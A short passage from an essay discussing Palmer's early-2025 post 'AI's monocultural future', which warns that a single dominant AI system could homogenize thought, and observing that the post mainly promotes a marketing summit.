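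In *AI's monocultural future*, a post from early 2025, Palmer worried about a different kind of dependence. OpenAI planned to replace its confusing choice of models with a single "reasoning engine". Palmer expected this to be convenient, since users would no longer have to work out which model was good at writing and which at programming. But Palmer feared that if one system came to dominate search, writing and decision-making, it would lead to a gradual "homogenization of thought", with the same AI logic behind every report and corporate strategy session.

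Palmer's concern about monoculture resembles the palace remark, because in both cases a great deal depends on one company. The warning is not about outages, prices or boardroom fights, and the post does not tell companies to buy from several suppliers. It invites readers who want to prepare their teams against "AI-groupthink" to a summit for marketing executives that Palmer was helping to run. The spread of multiple models should make a monoculture less likely, unless the competing models give much the same answers.
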